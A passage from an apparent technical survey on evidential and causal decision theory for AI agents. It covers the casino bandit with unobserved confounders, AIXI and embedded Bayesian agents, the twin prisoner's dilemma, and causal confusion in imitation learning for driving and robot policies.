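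The rule also works for the original robots. Smoking is better by 10 for a smoke-lover whatever it learns about itself, so it smokes. The others abstain because smoking is always worse for them by 1. In Newcomb's problem, the rule agrees with CDT because only taking both boxes satisfies it.

The difficulty is that several options can pass at once. The red mug passes by the same reasoning as the blue one. Buying nothing also passes, because a fan learns nothing about her team from the fact that she will buy nothing. Treutlein's smoke-lover may smoke, knowing that the hunter is coming, or abstain, fearing that he isn't. Demski considered choosing the acceptable option with the highest expected utility, but this could bring back EDT's mistake by favouring an action because it keeps the agent from learning bad news.

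Demski earlier suggested measuring how much better each action is than its alternative, given the beliefs that the action supports, and taking the action with the larger gain. Treutlein showed that this fails for his smoke-lover. Smoking gains 10 over abstaining, but abstaining gains at least 40 over smoking, since a robot that abstains has at most a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover.

### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

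The fan does well to follow her impulse. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe gamblers who would do better to resist theirs. A casino has two slot machines, and its owners have found that customers choose between them according to whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The customers don't realise this. The machines can detect drunkenness, and the owners set the pay-outs to match. Each of these four situations is equally common:

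| Situation | Customers' usual choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, no blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Customers always choose the worse machine, and on average they win 15% of the time on either one. The law requires a rate of at least 30%. To check, state inspectors recruit customers at random and pay them to play a machine picked by coin toss. In this test, each machine pays out 30% of the time, so the casino passes.

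Neither the records from the casino floor nor the inspectors' trial shows a difference between the machines. An EDT agent relying on the floor records would be indifferent between them, as would a CDT agent relying on the trial. Standard learning programs that experimented with the machines did no better than guessing, however long they played.

The remedy is for the gambler to notice which machine she is about to play and treat that inclination as an observation. If x is the machine she is inclined to play, she should choose the machine a with the highest

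E[U | inclined to x, do(a)]

She can work this out by combining the two sets of figures. Half of the inspectors' recruits were inclined to play machine 1, and from the floor records she knows that such people win on it 15% of the time. Let q be the chance of winning on machine 1 for people who were inclined to play machine 2. Then

30% = 1/2 × 15% + 1/2 × q, so q = 45%.

The same holds for machine 2. She triples her chance of winning by always playing the machine she wasn't going to play. She doesn't need to know that she is drunk or that the lights affect her.

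This shortcut works only when there are two options. With more, experimenters have to stop each player just before she acts, record which machine she was about to choose, and then assign her one at random. A learning program can collect the same information as it plays.

Bareinboim and colleagues simulated three learners, all using versions of Thompson sampling, over 1,000 rounds and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. They measured regret, which is roughly how many fewer wins a learner had than an ideal player who could see both drunkenness and the lights. They also tested a second set of pay-outs, in which machine 1 wins 40% of the time and machine 2 wins 15% in the floor records, but machine 1 wins 35% and machine 2 wins 37.5% in a randomised trial. The best policy is again to go against one's inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

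| Learner | Regret in the first casino | Regret in the second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Uses the inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Uses the inclination and the floor records | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing the inclination. The floor records also help because they already show how people fare when they follow their inclinations, so the learner has to discover only the effects of resisting them. But the simulation gives the learner the inclination as an input in every round, so it measures how much this information helps, not whether an agent could obtain it by examining itself.

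### What an inclination adds

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls this way of choosing an action the "counterfactual decision criterion", because it involves estimating how an agent that was about to do one thing would have fared by doing another. The best policy that uses the agent's inclination is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, since the agent can always disregard it. The two are equally good if no hidden factor affects both the inclination and the outcome.

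Unlike the colour of a machine, which a learner could observe whoever makes the choice, an inclination exists only if the agent gets as far as forming one. If an experimenter makes the choice by coin toss from the start, the trial bypasses the agent's deliberation and loses the information her inclination would have provided. An agent may also change her mind several times while deliberating, and the criterion uses only her final intention.

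Separating the intention from the act also avoids a problem that Demski's rule would have in the casino. If the gambler's final choice were itself the evidence about the hidden factors, learning that she would play one machine would make her prefer the other, so neither choice would satisfy Demski's rule. If she instead treats her inclination as the evidence and applies a fixed rule to it, she can choose a machine. She also meets Schulte and Poupart's condition of observation-equivalence, so she would make the same choice under EDT and CDT.

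If she knows that she will always switch, she might start by intending to play whichever machine she doesn't want, so as to end up with the other. Her stated intention would then no longer reveal the same thing as the recorded customers' habits.

The inclination can also belong to a person whom a machine advises or replaces. A fully automatic system loses whatever information that person's judgement carried. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated stock-control task in which a system that could consult the manager's intended order up to 10% of the time did only slightly better than one that never consulted it. A system that could consult it up to 90% of the time did almost as well as one that always did.

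Doctors, for example, respond to visual and auditory cues that are missing from patients' records. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) proposes letting a doctor treat each patient as usual until it becomes better for an algorithm to take over. The algorithm then uses the patient's records and the doctor's earlier decisions. The options include taking over immediately and never taking over, so the best rule of this kind does at least as well as either the doctor or a conventional algorithm alone.

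Laurendeau and colleagues point out that doctors have little reason to report a preference, or even to form one, if an algorithm will make the decision anyway. Their answers may become unreliable after the algorithm has overruled them several times. The proposed handover also avoids this problem, because nobody has to ask for the doctor's opinion once the algorithm has taken over.

### How natural is this kind of ignorance?

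People often seem to be unaware of what influences them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls the casino "far from contrived" and cites psychology research on decisions people make without knowing their reasons. This research supports only half of the example, because the hidden influence must also affect the outcome. In the casino, it does so because the owners arranged it. Bareinboim and colleagues mention a case in which nobody has to arrange this. Doctors may prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who are better nourished and would have recovered without it. If the doctors don't know this, their choices carry information about the patients' prospects that the doctors lack.

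Natural examples are harder to find for computer programs. Demski admits that the smoking robots are badly designed, though he thinks they are a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems. The design is also easy to fix. When a CDT robot in the original problem calculates the value of smoking, it gets −40 if it is a smoke-lover and −51 if it isn't. If the robot sent that number back to the part that holds its beliefs, it would learn which kind of robot it is.

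A commenter tried to build an example without such a flaw. An agent can attempt a mission with a 50% chance of success, or it can first run a resource-intensive calculation that will show whether the chance is really 1% or 99%. If it always ran the calculation and went ahead only when the result was 99%, nearly all its attempts would succeed. The commenter argued that an agent following EDT would therefore skip the calculation and go ahead. Demski replied that the agent knows it hasn't run the calculation and conditions on that as well. The commenter then conceded that the example mainly showed how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT differ.

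Hardware faults do affect programs without being detected, but CDT is a poor defence against them. A robot that notices it is about to do something bizarre should suspect that a cosmic ray has hit its circuits. If its causal diagram treats the fault as a cause of the action, CDT cuts the link between the two, so the robot cannot infer the fault from the action. Demski recommends redundant calculations and memory instead.

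Language models are a less clear case, because nobody writes down their preferences in a form the model could read. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models to make decisions that gave particular weights to different attributes of the options, without stating the weights in the training data. When asked, the models could report how heavily they weighed each attribute, and further training made their reports substantially more accurate. But a model that accurately reports its usual weights may still fail to detect something that affects a particular choice.

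Hidden influences thus arise without anyone having to stipulate them, at least in people. Demski did have to stipulate that the agent couldn't learn about them by noticing its own inclinations or calculations. If it can, the casino is no longer a problem under either theory. But noticing an inclination helps only if different hidden causes produce different inclinations. In Treutlein's problem, both kinds of CDT robot are inclined to abstain, so a smoke-lover would learn which kind it is only by seeing that it had valued smoking at −40 rather than −100.

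## Does a large enough set of hypotheses correct the error?

An agent can consider possible causes of its actions even if it cannot observe them. A Bayesian learner with a broad hypothesis class gives some prior weight to lesions, unnoticed habits and rigged casinos. It can work out from the evidence which of them is real only if those hypotheses imply different data.

### What the evidence can distinguish

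Let H1 be the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer, and H2 the hypothesis that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The numbers in each are chosen to fit the original population of 1,000, so ordinary medical records can't change the odds between them, however many there are.

A trial can. People made to smoke have a cancer risk of 47.5% under H1 and 22% under H2, so if an experimenter assigns twenty people to smoke and four of them get cancer, the odds move towards H2 by a factor of

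(0.22 / 0.475)^4 × (0.78 / 0.525)^16 ≈ 0.046 × 564 ≈ 26

Ortega (2011), in *Bayesian Causal Induction*, works through a very small case. A device has a green light and a red light. Each is on half the time, and when one is on, the other is on with probability 3/4. Either the green light drives the red one or the reverse, and both hypotheses start at 1/2. Seeing both lights on leaves them there. But suppose someone uses a switch to turn the green light on, and the red light comes on too. If green drives red, the chance of this was 3/4. If red drives green, the switch has no effect on the red light, and the chance was only 1/2. So

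P(green drives red) = (3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5

One press of the switch is weak evidence, but if the red light came on in 15 out of 20 presses, the odds would be about 14 to 1.

Recording more facts about the same people doesn't always help. Suppose the medical records also show who has the lesion. The records fit H2, but they fit a world in which smoking causes the lesion and the lesion causes cancer equally well. In that world, forcing everyone to smoke would raise the cancer rate to 47.5%. An agent can rule that world out if it knows that people are born with the lesion, but it can't learn this from the frequencies.

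An agent can use ordinary records to tell H1 from H2 if the records include something that changes how much people smoke and has no other connection with cancer. Suppose some regions introduce a tobacco tax to balance their budgets, and smoking there falls from 32% to 16%. H1 implies that cancer falls from 22% to 16%, and H2 implies that it stays at 22%. The tax can replace an experiment as long as the agent is right that it has no other connection with cancer. Ortega notes that methods that infer causes from patterns of independence need at least three variables, so they can't be used on smoking and cancer alone.

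A larger hypothesis class can even make learning harder. Ortega connects a second device, with a green spinner and a red spinner, to the first and assumes that colour plays the same role in both: either green drives red in both devices, or red drives green in both. The experiment with the lights then raises to 3/5 the probability that the green spinner drives the red one, although nobody has touched the spinners. If the agent instead allows all four combinations and considers them equally likely, it learns nothing about the spinners from the lights. Ortega leaves open where such restrictions on the hypotheses should come from.

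### Whether other people's choices are like one's own

A smoker faces a similar problem of extrapolation when she applies what she knows about other people to herself. H2 covers what makes other people smoke, and she also needs a view about what produces her own choice. That splits H2 in two:

- **H2-same**: the lesion influences her choice as much as it influences anyone's.
- **H2-different**: the lesion influences other people's choices, but hers comes from a calculation that the lesion doesn't affect.

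For simplicity, suppose that all three hypotheses give her the same chance of smoking, so that her choice alone doesn't favour any of them. Under H1 and H2-same, her risk of cancer is 47.5% if she smokes and 10% if she doesn't. Under H2-different, it is 22% either way. The table shows what happens if she starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third. The last two columns show the expected utility of smoking minus that of abstaining.

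| Evidence | H1 | H2-same | H2-different | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of ordinary records | 33% | 33% | 33% | −15.0 | −2.5 |
| Twenty people assigned to smoke, four with cancer | 2% | 49% | 49% | −9.1 | +9.3 |
| Twenty smokers who chose as she does, four with cancer | 4% | 4% | 93% | +7.3 | +8.7 |

After seeing the trial in the second row, the EDT agent is almost certain that smoking is harmless. She still abstains, because she thinks there is about an even chance that her smoking would be a symptom of the lesion. A CDT agent with the same beliefs smokes, since she only needs to know whether smoking causes cancer.

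The evidence in the third row comes from people who reached their decision by the same kind of calculation as hers. Although nobody assigned them to smoke, their results are more useful to the EDT agent than the trial's, because four cancers in twenty would be unsurprising only under H2-different. An agent that faces the same kind of choice many times, such as a program that picks treatments for a series of patients, can collect this evidence from its own record. Someone who decides only once whether to smoke can't, because she sees her own result after she has decided.

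A rich class can help by including H2-different. Without that hypothesis, the EDT agent would value smoking 27.5 lower than abstaining, whatever evidence came in. But including it doesn't determine how much weight it deserves. Until she has data on choices like hers, the EDT agent smokes only if her prior for H2-different is above about 73%.

A preference for simple hypotheses may favor the wrong one here. "The lesion influences everyone's choices" is shorter than "the lesion influences everyone's choices except mine". The exception becomes less arbitrary if the hypotheses describe how the lesion works, for example by producing cravings in people who act on them. Such a hypothesis already explains why an agent that chooses by calculation differs from the others.

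### Agents that treat their actions as inputs

The largest hypothesis classes in the literature belong to universal agents, which are mathematical ideals that no computer could run. Marcus Hutter introduced the best known of them, AIXI, in 2000. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and put out percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Shorter programs get more prior weight, as in Solomonoff induction. After each round AIXI updates the weight of each program by

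new weight ∝ old weight × P(percept | program, history, action)

and it plans its future actions to earn the most reward under the resulting average.

The formula has no factor for the probability of the action, so AIXI never treats its own choice as evidence about which program is true. The form of its hypotheses builds in the intervention rule. AIXI can't consider H2-same, because none of its programs generates the agent's choices. In the smoking problem, it would therefore behave like the CDT agent in the table and smoke once it had the trial results.

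The assumption that AIXI's actions come from outside the world is built into its design, not learned. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. A real agent runs on hardware that is part of its environment, and the environment may contain other agents running the same code. To allow for this, an agent has to model its own actions as events in the world, and so decide again whether to treat them as evidence.

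### Evidence from past, present and future actions

When an agent makes many decisions in a row, it has more than one way to treat its actions as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* defines three rules for such an agent. Let h be the history of actions and percepts so far, s a hidden state of the world, e the next percept and π the agent's policy for the rest of its life. The rules predict the next percept as follows, summing over the hidden states:

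Action-evidential: Σ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a)

Policy-evidential: Σ P(s | h, π) × P(e | s, h, π)

Causal: Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

An action-evidential agent treats the action it is about to take as evidence about the hidden state. A policy-evidential agent also uses what it would do in every situation it might later face. A causal agent treats neither as evidence. There is no separate policy-causal rule, because intervening on future actions provides no evidence about the present.

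The paper compares the rules using a version of the smoking lesion in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. Stroking a kitten is harmless and enjoyable. Before the agent meets a kitten, it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The causal agent sees the doctor and later strokes the kitten. The action-evidential agent sees the doctor but leaves the kitten alone, so it misses only a small pleasure. The policy-evidential agent neither sees the doctor nor strokes the kitten. It already knows that it wouldn't stroke a kitten if it met one, and takes this as a sign that it is healthy, so it misses the treatment as well.

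The causal agent has this problem too. The history h contains its earlier actions, and all three rules treat these as evidence about the hidden state. Suppose a CDT agent is unsure whether she has the lesion and decides to smoke based on an estimated risk of 22%. Once she smokes, that action is part of the history, and if her model treats her as an ordinary smoker, her estimate rises to 47.5%. Under Ortega and Braun's rule, it would stay at 22%. The correct estimate depends on whether the lesion influenced her choice, which is the difference between H2-same and H2-different.

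*Sequential Extensions* also observes that we can merge all of a model's hidden states into one without changing the probability of any action or percept. Merging doesn't change what either kind of evidential agent does, since its choices depend only on those probabilities, but it may change what the causal agent does. If we merge the states in H2, the lesion disappears and its effects become part of chance. Smokers still get cancer 47.5% of the time and abstainers 10%, but only smoking is left in the model to explain the gap, so the model is now H1. A CDT agent therefore needs a model with the right hidden states, but we can't tell whether a model has them from how accurately it predicts ordinary records. The paper leaves open how to decide, in general, which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

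### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its own world is to give it hypotheses about the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this agent, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypothesis class contains every process that a program could simulate, including programs that stop partway. When joint AIXI considers an action a after a history h, it weights the programs by

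weight ∝ prior weight × P(h, a | program)

and predicts the next percept with the weighted average. The action it is considering therefore shifts the weights before it has any effect on the world. A program that gave this action a probability of 90% gains a factor of nine over a program that gave it 10%. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes joint AIXI a kind of action-evidential agent.

Joint AIXI's large hypothesis class doesn't guarantee that it will quickly learn how its own actions come about, because the class doesn't include its own behaviour. Joint AIXI chooses actions by maximising over its own predictions, and no program in the class can carry out that calculation. The class therefore lacks a grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter can't assume anything useful about how the actions relate to the agent's beliefs, so they ask what the agent would learn if an adversary picked its actions.

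They test this with an environment that only repeats the agent's action, 0 or 1, back to it. They use an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence to prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the echo. The product of the probabilities it gives to the echoes falls to zero as the sequence continues.

AIXI itself doesn't have this problem. Suppose the echo program has a prior weight of 1/1,000. Because AIXI doesn't have to predict the actions, that program is right every time, and the product of AIXI's probabilities for the echoes never falls below 1/1,000. For the product to stay above that bound over an unlimited number of rounds, the individual probabilities must approach 1. Joint AIXI also has programs that describe the echo correctly, but each must predict the actions as well, and it loses weight whenever it gives a low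 probability to the action taken.

Because some programs in the class stop producing output, joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. With the small change of rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1, the agent eventually predicts the echo with near certainty, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for every deterministic environment in which the interaction never stops. So the original agent kept giving too much probability to there being no next symbol, rather than coming to expect the wrong echo.

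They doubt that the positive result extends to environments with an element of chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the harmful sequences of actions itself. The theorem shows that such sequences exist and that no program can compute them, but this doesn't rule out joint AIXI choosing one, because its choices are not computable either.

Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that keeps the programs for whole histories but scores them only on how well they predicted the percepts, given the actions. Ortega's 2026 universal learner updates on its own turns in the same way. Wyeth and Hutter's mixture learns the echo for any sequence of actions, because a program no longer loses weight for failing to predict those actions. A hypothesis may still describe the agent's choices as a symptom of something hidden, but the agent's own behaviour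 can't count as evidence for it.

### An agent that belongs to its own hypothesis class

Joint AIXI's difficulty would disappear if its hypothesis class contained the process that produces its own actions. This is hard to arrange, especially when agents predict each other. Suppose agent A considers a list of policies that agent B might follow, and B does the same for A. B's best policy, given its beliefs about A, may not be on A's list. If we add it, A's beliefs change, and so may A's best policy, which then has to go on B's list. That may change B's best policy, and so on.

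Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) solve the problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with programs that can consult an oracle. The oracle answers questions about the probabilities the agents use, even though those probabilities are averages over programs that consult the same oracle. The difficult step is proving that a self-consistent set of answers exists. They prove this for a new kind of oracle and also adapt an older construction. The resulting classes contain every world a computer could simulate, as well as worlds that contain agents of this kind (or, with the new oracle, ever closer approximations to them).

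Meulemans and colleagues call their agents embedded Bayesian agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and the agent updates on both. It then chooses actions by the action-evidential rule. The researchers give two reasons for not using the causal rule. The evidential rule allows forms of cooperation that the causal rule excludes, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions.

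If the agent's class contains the true universe, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This holds even if the environment isn't stable or includes other agents that are learning. The total expected error over all time is at most −ln w, where w is the prior weight of the true universe and error is measured with the same divergence as in the bound on Ortega's imitator.

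The guarantee doesn't cover options that the agent never tries. As in the five-and-ten problem, an embedded agent that always abstains from smoking may never find out whether it was right about the risk. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, each agent can hold beliefs that make its own policy look best and that its observations will never contradict. Any mistaken abstention can therefore persist.

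### Why a simplicity prior links the agent to its world

An agent's prior is decoupled if learning its own policy would tell it nothing about its environment. In that case the prior weight of a universe is the product of two separate weights:

w(policy, environment) = w(policy) × w(environment)

An embedded agent with a decoupled prior makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent that treats its actions as inputs. Any way in which embedded agents behave differently, good or bad, therefore comes from coupling in the prior.

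Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior, which favours universes with short programs, is always coupled, whichever programming language is used to measure length. The coupling between a policy and an environment can be arbitrarily strong. The proof relies on the fact that a policy and an environment can share a long routine. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with a second, unrelated agent of the same size takes about 2,000 bits, but a universe with a copy takes only slightly more than 1,000, because its program can reuse the first agent's description. The joint weight is then far larger than the product of the separate weights.

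If a prior gives some combinations more weight than the product, it must give others less. Coupling speeds up learning in universes where the agent resembles its surroundings in the way the prior favours, and can slow it down in others. The coupled agent predicts at least as well as the decoupled one on average, when universes are weighted by the prior. But this weighting assumes the prior is a fair guide to which universes exist. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that coupling in general can be arbitrary, and that a prior could link environments to policies that don't resemble them at all.

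The argument from short programs favours helpful and harmful links equally. It favours a world in which another agent runs the same code, where the link can help the agent predict the other's behaviour. It also favours a world in which one lesion explains everybody's smoking, including the agent's, where the link may lead the agent to give up smoking needlessly.

### Information or error in the twin prisoner's dilemma

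The twin prisoner's dilemma is the standard case in which the link seems to be real. An agent plays against an exact copy of itself. As before, each player gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copies can't influence each other, so a CDT agent expects to get 1 more by confessing, whatever the other does, and confesses. An EDT agent that knows the other is a copy expects 2 from staying silent and 1 from confessing, so it stays silent.

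Meulemans and colleagues consider two copies that don't know they are copies and have to learn it over many rounds. Each cares only about the current round, and both use the same prior. This gives a probability α to the other player being a copy, and 1 − α to its policy being an independent draw from a large set. Let m be the prior probability that an independently drawn policy would have made the moves seen so far. As long as the two players' moves have matched,

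P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

Staying silent is better by 1 if the other player is a copy, and confessing is better by 1 if it isn't. The agent therefore stays silent once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose α is 10%, and an unrelated policy has a one-in-two chance of matching each move. The copies start by confessing. After three rounds P(copy) is 47%, and after four it is 64%, so both stay silent from the fifth round onwards.

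Suppose instead that the prior gives 20% to the policy of always confessing. While the copies confess, m can't fall below 20%, so P(copy) can't rise above 36%, and they confess forever. Both agents have a grain of truth, and each comes to predict the other's moves correctly. But an unrelated player who always confesses would have made the same moves as a copy, so further play can't distinguish the two hypotheses, just as ordinary records can't distinguish H1 from H2.

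Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short descriptions supports a large α, but whether it does depends on the programming language used to measure length. An agent that knows its own program can describe a copy of itself with a short phrase, but "always confesses" is a short phrase too. If describing the copy takes five bits and "always confesses" takes four, α is about 3%, m stays above 6%, and the copies never cooperate. If the lengths are swapped, the copies can cooperate.

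Whether the link is information depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose we replace one copy in the pair that cooperated from the fifth round with a simple program that confesses four times and then always stays silent. The remaining agent sees the same moves as before, so it also stays silent and collects 2 in each round, when it could have had 3 by confessing. It believes that confessing would bring only 1, because it expects the other player to confess as well, and since it never confesses again, it never learns that this is wrong. With a real copy the same belief would have been correct, at least in the sense that two agents with the same deterministic program and the same history can't make different moves. Defenders of CDT would add that even then the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

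Treating an agent's actions as inputs doesn't remove the ambiguity. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent of the same general type as AIXI that observes the other player's move and its own reward after each round. One of its hypotheses is an environment that copies whatever move the agent makes. If two such agents give this hypothesis enough prior weight, they end up cooperating as the embedded agents did, each believing that its silence causes the other's. This belief is false, since both players move at the same time, but it fits their data perfectly. The agents mistook a correlation between two similar programs for an effect of their own choices, even though they never treated an action as evidence about a hidden state.

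Meulemans and colleagues also define a standard for judging whether an agent's policy is best given its actual relationship to the other agents. The standard requires a probability distribution over possible universes, which determines what else would change if the agent acted differently. For twins, the other player's move would change along with the agent's, while the simple program's move would stay the same. In their definition, this distribution comes from outside the agents, for example from a designer who knows that both run the same code, and it has the same role as the causal diagram in CDT. The agents' beliefs can converge without ever matching this distribution, and some of the stable patterns of behaviour they reach are not best under any such distribution.

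## Agents trained on records of other agents' behaviour

Trial and error is a dangerous way to learn to drive, so engineers often start from recordings of people driving. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a program learns to predict the driver's actions from camera footage, and then acts on its predictions. It never has to estimate what an action causes, but it can still go wrong by treating something that merely accompanies the driver's actions as a reason for them.

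### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two programs that learn to drive from the same recorded drives. One gets the view through the windscreen, and the other also gets the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the driver's braking accurately, but only the first drives well. The second drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car brakes.

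An invented example shows why the extra information does harm. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes once for 50 frames, and the light in each frame shows whether she was braking in the frame before. A program that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.8% of the time. Training favours it over a program that watches for pedestrians and is right 99% of the time. Testing the light-copying program on other recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the driver is still working the brake in those.

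Schulte and Poupart use the do-operator to describe the mistake. In the example, P(brake | light on) is 98%. If someone rewired the light and switched it on at random, the driver would brake no more than usual, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 5%. They suggest a clone should learn the second kind of probability, which describes what the driver would do if somebody put her in a given situation.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to what the clone could see. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones that didn't, or never did as well. In Pong, the clone that saw the number played worse than the one that didn't, even though it predicted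 the expert's moves more accurately.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" cites a driving experiment in a realistic video game, where researchers had not deliberately added a misleading input. An agent trained to imitate demonstrations predicted them better when it received the car's recent path. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance of an agent trained without that information (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the number of collisions varied widely.

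More recordings of the same kind can help if they include frames where the two explanations predict different actions. The invented drive has two such frames in every thousand, and a program that fitted them all would learn to brake for a pedestrian while the light was off. But if the light came on in the same frame as the brake, both explanations would fit every frame. No number of drives or size of network would then be enough to tell which was right, just as a million medical records wouldn't be enough to tell the lesion hypothesis from the direct one.

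### Finding the right inputs by trying them

In De Haan and colleagues' fix, each hypothesis is a set of inputs that might influence the expert, so n inputs give 2ⁿ hypotheses. They trained a single network that takes a list of the inputs it may use, which gives it a policy for every hypothesis. The learner then runs a few trials with some of these policies and tracks which inputs go with high rewards. Alternatively, it can ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most.

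With rewards, the learner found the right inputs for the hopping robot within tens of trials. Another method, which trains a clone until its behaviour is hard to tell from the expert's, needed about 1,500 trials. Using rewards also worked in the Atari games, but asking the expert didn't.

The recordings alone would have pointed to the wrong input. In one task, the expert's previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next one, while one of the two real causes carried only 0.38. A standard statistical test for causes would also have failed, rejecting the real causes along with the false one, because none of the three inputs carried more than 0.03 bits once the previous situation and action were known.

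### The same mistake in recent robots

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues added the misleading input by hand, but that the previous action often misleads clones even when nobody adds it, because recent frames reveal it. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies still use only the current frame because adding earlier ones often worsens performance.

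Copying the previous action is only part of the explanation. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that a newer type of policy depends on its past actions less than the expert does. A long history contains many other accidental patterns that a policy can pick up, so *BPP* uses a model that understands images and text to pick out a few meaningful moments, and gives the policy only those.

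Training on very large collections of recordings doesn't always prevent such problems, although some developers hoped it would. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) tested three policies trained on OXE, a widely used collection, and found that all three relied on shortcuts. It attributes the shortcuts to a lack of variety within the collection's parts and large differences between them. If one laboratory always films the same task in the same kitchen, a robot can recognise the task from the kitchen and ignore its instructions. More recordings from that kitchen wouldn't change this. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation.

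Rebalancing the existing data can be enough to correct an agent that confuses correlation with causation. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Most of the horizontal pulls in its training data had a white background, so the robot could choose by background colour instead. The researchers traced its failures to those demonstrations and rebalanced the data, and the robot then succeeded 84% of the time against a white background.

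### When the expert knows more than the learner

The brake light was an extra input that the driver didn't use. A learner can also lack something the expert did use, like the location of the prize in prize-or-frog. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual guarantees for imitation assume the expert and imitator have the same inputs.

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, give an example with two doors. Behind one is gold worth 10, and behind the other is a tiger that costs 100. Listening first costs 1 and reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so she never listens. A clone that copies her opens each door half the time, which gives it an average of

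0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

An agent that listened first would get 9 (ignoring the small discount for delay in the original example). As in prize-or-frog, if the clone treated its own actions as interventions, it would correct its expectations but still make the same choice. More recordings wouldn't help either, because the expert doesn't listen in any of them.

Vuorio and colleagues have the agent work out what the expert wants instead of copying what she does. The demonstrations don't show how large the penalty for listening is, so the designers supply a prior for it. The agent also needs a simulator to practise in. With both, it can work out that listening is worthwhile.

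*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar gap in a program that accepts or rejects patients. One expert in the study could see which patients would arrive later, and almost never turned away a high-priority patient. A program that copies this expert has to decide without that knowledge, so it does worse than the expert however well it learns.

Language models can have this problem when the teacher is a copy of the model with the correct answer in its prompt. *DAPD* (2026) found that the student learned the teacher's confidence without the information that justified it. The problem shrank when the student and teacher had the same information, even though the teacher was still created with the same kind of prompt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, reports that such teachers have lowered reasoning models'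 scores by up to 17%.

### Choosing inputs with a causal diagram

An imitator can make both mistakes at once, by lacking information the expert used and relying on a poor substitute. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot crossing a windy maze. The expert knows which way its body is pointing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. An eastward gust pushes the compass towards east and makes the expert turn right, so the imitator learns to turn right when the compass points east. The imitator then walks into walls when the wind changes.

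Their remedy is to choose the imitator's inputs using a causal diagram. Given those inputs, the diagram may connect the action to the outcome only through the action's effects. The compass fails this test because both the wind and the robot's direction affect its reading, so knowing the reading links the two. For example, if the compass points east, learning that the robot faces north makes a strong wind more likely. The robot's position, joint angles and speed pass the test.

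Tagor and colleagues compared four imitation methods with and without this correction. They also tested a humanoid robot with a vibration sensor that earth tremors disturb. The table gives the success rate of the best method in each group after the wind or tremors changed.

| Task | Expert | Best ordinary imitator | Best corrected imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 90.7% |
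| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The differences in the last row are too small to mean much. In the other tasks the correction made a large difference, but only after conditions changed. While the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the ordinary imitators did about as well, and sometimes better, because the compass was informative. More demonstrations in that wind would only have confirmed that the compass was useful.

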